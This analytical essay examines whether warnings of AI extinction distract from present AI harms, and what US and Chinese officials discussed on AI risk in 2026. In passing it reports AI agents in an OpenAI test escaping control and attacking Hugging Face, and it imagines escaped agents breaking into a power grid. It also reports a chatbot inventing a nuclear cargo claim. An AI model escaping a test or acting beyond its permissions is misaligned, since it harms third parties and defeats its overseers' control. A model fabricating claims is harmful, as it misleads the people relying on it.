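Ball wants urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright and political deepfakes. He cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who argues that claims about existential threats may hide real dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to. Ball also objects to descriptions of the July attack. News reports said that a model had "gone rogue", and METR's investigators wrote of agents with "coordinators" and "R&D projects", as if OpenAI's staff had not been responsible for the test. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors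 made the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023. It has more force now that there is an actual failure for which to assign blame, although OpenAI's report did admit to weak security and missed warnings.

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal doubt that AI will cause extinction but take catastrophic misuse seriously. They say fear of autonomous machines has diverted time and attention from the ways people could misuse AI. Their version of the distraction argument is unusual because the neglected concern is another extreme risk, rather than discrimination or fraud.

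The Breakthrough Journal article argues that extinction is the wrong standard, citing a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but such a war might still kill billions, so the finding would hardly reassure anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes. Longtermists would still reply that extinction is worse. The article also does not measure how much attention has been diverted, and Amodei's essay is a counterexample because it names cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control.

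### Critics who put other dangers first

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that the debate over superintelligence is mostly beside the point because error-prone AI is already doing great harm. He still thinks people should worry about superintelligence and find out what happened at Hugging Face.

Marcetic's leading example is a report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An American military analyst used a chatbot to help write it in the spring of 2026, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials realised the claim was false. One of CNN's sources said AI "almost started a war". Marcetic also partly blames trust in Maven, a targeting tool made by Palantir, for an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls,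 and he worries about students who let chatbots do their thinking.

The ship is an awkward example for an argument about present harms. Nobody was hurt, and Marcetic takes the episode so seriously because a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear, which he says really could threaten human survival. He and Coxon disagree partly about whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from AI that is too clever or from AI that people trust too much. Officials could address both risks, but they would need different measures. A rule that analysts must check a chatbot's claims against another source probably would have caught the false claim about the ship's cargo, while tests for superintelligence would not have.

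The Nation takes a similar position, with AI warfare as its main concern. It says researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering" and calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. But it argues that controlling the technology would not be enough, because governments also need to punish people who use it to commit war crimes. An international treaty on superintelligence might not address those crimes.

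In November WIRED asked experts from several fields what they feared most. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* describes six of their answers:

| Expert | Field or organisation | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Heidy Khlaaf | AI Now Institute | Catastrophic failures if nuclear facilities rely on AI |
| Steph Guerra | RAND Corporation | AI that helps people develop dangerous pathogens |
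| Sayash Kapoor | Computer science | A temporary advantage for cyberattackers |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | Power concentrated in a few companies or countries |
| Natalie Foster | Economic Security Project | New jobs without existing social protections |
| John DeNero | University of California, Berkeley | Students who no longer learn by solving problems themselves |

None of the six answers is loss of control, though Bengio, who has warned about it elsewhere, wants companies to slow down. At least two of the other answers involve possible mass deaths. Khlaaf's answer is particularly hard to place in either camp. She works for an institute known for research on present harms and complains that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, but she fears a nuclear disaster. For her, the evidence matters more than the size of the danger. Engineers can test an AI system's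 error rate before anyone uses it at a reactor, but nobody can run a comparable test for extinction.

### Did present harms lose attention?

Before Coxon resigned, much of the backlash against AI was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, told Ball that the tweets from Coxon and Hubinger had received huge coverage, as "these kinds of things always do". Both accounts are impressions from experienced observers rather than counts. The 153 million views of Coxon's post show how far his warning spread, but not what people would otherwise have read.

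Anyone counting that autumn's stories must decide how to classify an article like Marcetic's, which begins with the extinction debate and then discusses war and education at length. The extinction warnings may have given him a reason to publish a story on present harms. The public, at least, could worry about both. Franzen reports that the Blue Rose poll behind Shor's 64% figure on humanity's survival also found that 80% expected extensive job losses.

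Congress offers somewhat better support for the distraction argument. The main federal proposals that Common Dreams describes from that summer and autumn were all about the most powerful models:

- The Frontier Act, from 23 July, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports from the largest developers.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from 3 September, would pause advanced development and permanently ban AI that could exceed human abilities.
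- A bipartisan Senate bill planned for September would let the government block the release of unsafe models and make developers liable if they failed to design against catastrophe.

But the first two bills came before Coxon's resignation, and the first appeared only two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, so its sponsors had probably been working on it already. The House then went into recess without passing any of them. Bills on deepfakes or biased hiring software would have faced the same recess. For those weeks, the election calendar explains the lack of new federal law on either danger better than competition between the two does.

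The warnings resumed in late November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people might lose control of superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded that reining in frontier laboratories, pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence must be "our top priority in Congress". Most people who warn of extinction avoid saying which issues should get lower priority. If the Congress that meets in January 2027 takes her advice, its schedule will show which other AI bills have to wait.

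## What do the United States and China discuss when they discuss AI risk?

American and Chinese officials mainly discuss AI dangers that could spread from one country to the other or draw the two into a war, such as accidents, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and military decisions made without human involvement. Published accounts of their talks don't mention discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. They also don't mention any limit on how fast companies develop AI, which many people who fear extinction want most.

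### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks then stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this was partly due to the choice of delegates, and advise both governments to send senior officials and technical experts together.

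That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and probably required neither of them to give up much. It was also hard to verify, since neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different. He pointed out that the newest American models had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. Someone could misuse such a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether its developers worked in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

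American media reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China cautions that officials had not confirmed this. When reporters asked Trump which guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he said the ones "that we talk about all the time". Asked whether the risks included biological, nuclear or cyber ones, he said "Could be, yeah". The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) thinks the ambiguity suits both governments, because they can talk about governing AI without competing any less.

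Beijing soon confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). China had suggested that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the talks. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. In September the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The choice of negotiators may have helped keep the agenda narrow, since finance officials have little reason to bring up biased hiring software.

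Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that month, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue was to meet next by November. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported that China, in its own statement, called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence".

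The administration uses the dialogue's American name to refer to AI in general, though the name makes the dialogue sound like a victory for people who fear extinction. The dialogue could therefore cover an unsafe chatbot or a faulty benefits system without any change to its terms, but officials have chosen to leave out present harms.

### What the incident channel could do

The United States and China both announced an AI safety channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The main argument for it is that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, as a Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns.

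If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Beijing might suspect American intelligence and retaliate. Washington might keep the accident from becoming a conflict if it could quickly explain what had happened and help to stop the agents.

For this to work, Washington would have to know about the accident. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face three days after the victim disclosed it, so a government that relied on the company for warning would have learned of it no sooner. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Unless the two governments settle these questions in advance, officials will be tempted to keep quiet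 about an embarrassing accident until it is too late for a warning to help.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. But he said nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing is probably the most useful item for anyone worried about loss of control, though sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails.

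Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report.

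This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said much the same and did not mention limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far only American officials have said so.

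"Involved" is also vague. It could mean that a commander approves an operation once and lets software choose hundreds of targets, or that a person must confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said which it means or how anyone would monitor compliance. The looser reading would permit a system like Lavender, since people gave the orders in Gaza. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that less than a week after the Washington summit, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

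Even a strict version would address only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It would limit what officers may hand over to a machine, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no military role and acted without permission.

Some outlets claimed more in their headlines, such as BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase goes back to Trump's remarks after the meeting, which are better evidence of a friendly conversation than of an agreement. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions.

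Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting the same day. He said afterwards that all three broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI for security threats. But their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that all three governments published similar versions, so no single government cut AI from its own copy.

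### What the two governments say they discuss

The table draws on press reports of the September statements, Bessent's remarks and the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen. A topic marked "not mentioned" may still have been discussed, because the leaders spoke in private and their governments published only summaries.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Direct channel | Direct channel |
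| Testing before release | Exchange of methods expected | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI | People to stay in command | AI to remain under human control |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination and surveillance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lost jobs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Slower development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

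Job losses are a notable omission because both governments face them at home. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, compares two Chinese policy documents. The 2024 version was vague about job losses, while the later one warned, as he remembers it, that labour would lose value relative to capital. The later version also gave more prominence to misuse and loss of control. Concern about an extreme risk and an everyday harm thus grew together in Chinese domestic policy, but only the extreme risk seems to have reached the talks with Washington.

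The talks did cover some present harms. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and the South China Morning Post names criminal gangs among the two countries' shared worries. So the agenda favours dangers that cross borders, whether they are extreme risks or present harms, over those that each government can treat as a domestic matter.

### Why catastrophe is easier to discuss than rights

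Each government has a selfish interest in the other's precautions against catastrophe. If Chinese developers stop their models from helping terrorists make a virus, Americans are safer too. When Chinese police remove ethnic bias from their software, however, the benefit goes to people in China, and American negotiators may have to give up something else to get that change. Economic damage can also cross borders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would be felt around the world.

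A discussion of rights also tends to become an exchange of accusations. An American official who raises surveillance is criticising how the Communist Party governs, and a Chinese official can reply by citing Americans arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Something similar happened at the Geneva talks when the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. Officials can plan for a future accident without blaming each other because nobody has caused it yet. The Shenzhen declaration also suggests that these governments dislike outside judgement, since its paragraph on the International Criminal Court says such bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction".

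Experts on both sides recommend starting with the easier subjects. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China on which they presented loss of control as a common problem. The scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* lists cyberattacks, biological threats, unintended escalation and loss of human control as dangers the two countries share.

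Shared danger may explain why the governments chose these subjects, but it has not led them to accept limits. In Shenzhen Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two statements are compatible if by moderate regulations he meant national or voluntary rules that the countries would only compare. He also told Fox that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which probably excludes a pause.

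Beijing has not offered to slow down either. In May its foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers should work together to promote the technology's development (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). After the September summit it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

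The chip controls are the hardest test of the idea that a shared danger brings rivals together, because they are meant to slow only one side. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By this logic, greater danger is a reason to go faster. Someone worried about extinction could still defend the controls, since a larger American lead might give American companies time to be careful. Amodei's essay on slowing down warned of the security risk if Chinese companies pulled ahead. But the controls also give Chinese officials a reason to distrust American talk of safety, and the incident channel depends on trust. Accusations of theft also strain that trust. A White House memo last spring accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity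 with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Global Times is a Chinese state-run paper, but Bessent's remarks support Cui's view.

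### Everyone else

Other countries have no vote in talks between the United States and China. The UN dialogue in Geneva was open to all 193 member states, but Tanner and colleagues describe it as one of several forums that summer, alongside separate American and Chinese initiatives. The Congolese foreign minister's complaint about technologies designed elsewhere would also apply to rules that Washington and Beijing design for everyone.

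The best defence of talks between just the United States and China is that they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. They could probably reach an agreement faster than 193 governments could, and an effective one would also protect people in Kinshasa. This argument holds for risks such as a virus or an escaped AI system, but not for harms to a Kenyan data labeller or to someone whose government has bought facial recognition from abroad, because neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to represent them.

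The G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December could in principle bring more countries into the discussion, since its members include India, Brazil and South Africa. But *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reports that in early December Trump expected Xi to attend, and 14 or 15 leaders from outside the G20 to be present more or less without speaking. The two presidents' trade truce also expires on 10 January, so AI may get little of their time.

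Rivalry with China also affects what Americans discuss among themselves. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Hendrix (2026) published the transcript of a panel he moderated on 11 September at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. He asked the speakers to set China aside for a moment. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations responded by raising openness, due process and accountability. She said Americans should know how companies develop and finance AI. She also mentioned a data centre in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby, and said officials rushing to support AI had cut short the permit process meant to protect them.

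Duffy did not blame China for that rush, and after setting the rivalry aside she turned straight to present harms, though one answer is weak evidence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who was on the same panel, had co-written the statement after the Paris summit that blamed the AI race for drawing attention away from what people use AI for. The other two speakers were Jack Shanahan, a retired air force officer, and Miro Plueckebaum of Oxford's AI governance initiative, so the panel included people who study military, technical and everyday dangers. Trump and Xi had finance officials prepare their talks.

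### Displacement or rivalry?

The talks gave people who fear extinction an incident channel with no agreed threshold, an expected exchange on testing, and general language about human control, but no pause, inspections or binding limit. They should have gained more if extreme risk had pushed present harms out of the talks. Rivalry can explain why both present harms and these stricter measures were left out. Each government fears that slowing down would let the other win, and neither wants the other to judge how it treats its own people.

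A weaker form of displacement is possible. Any time the leaders spent on AI during their hour in Shenzhen seems to have gone to security and control, and none of it to workers or welfare claimants. But without the fear of catastrophe, they would probably have spent that time on other business. Trump wanted Xi to "do more for our farmers", and both had tariffs and Iran to discuss. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips.

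The timing also counts against the idea that extinction warnings pushed present harms out of the talks. Trump had rescinded federal measures against AI discrimination in January 2025, long before the extinction warnings of September 2026. In June 2026 he issued two documents that firmly treated AI safety as a matter of national security, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. His negotiators were therefore unlikely to raise discrimination with China, with or without the warnings. The one subject that may have been dropped is the Americans' complaint in Geneva about China's misuse of AI. It is missing from the 2026 accounts, but a change of president and a wish for friendlier relations explain that at least as well as fear of superintelligence does.

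AI-assisted fraud would be a good test of whether rivalry limits the agenda. It is a present harm that crosses borders, and neither government would be embarrassed to discuss it. If rivalry is the obstacle, a joint effort against fraud should be easier to add to the agenda than a rule on surveillance or a slower pace of development.
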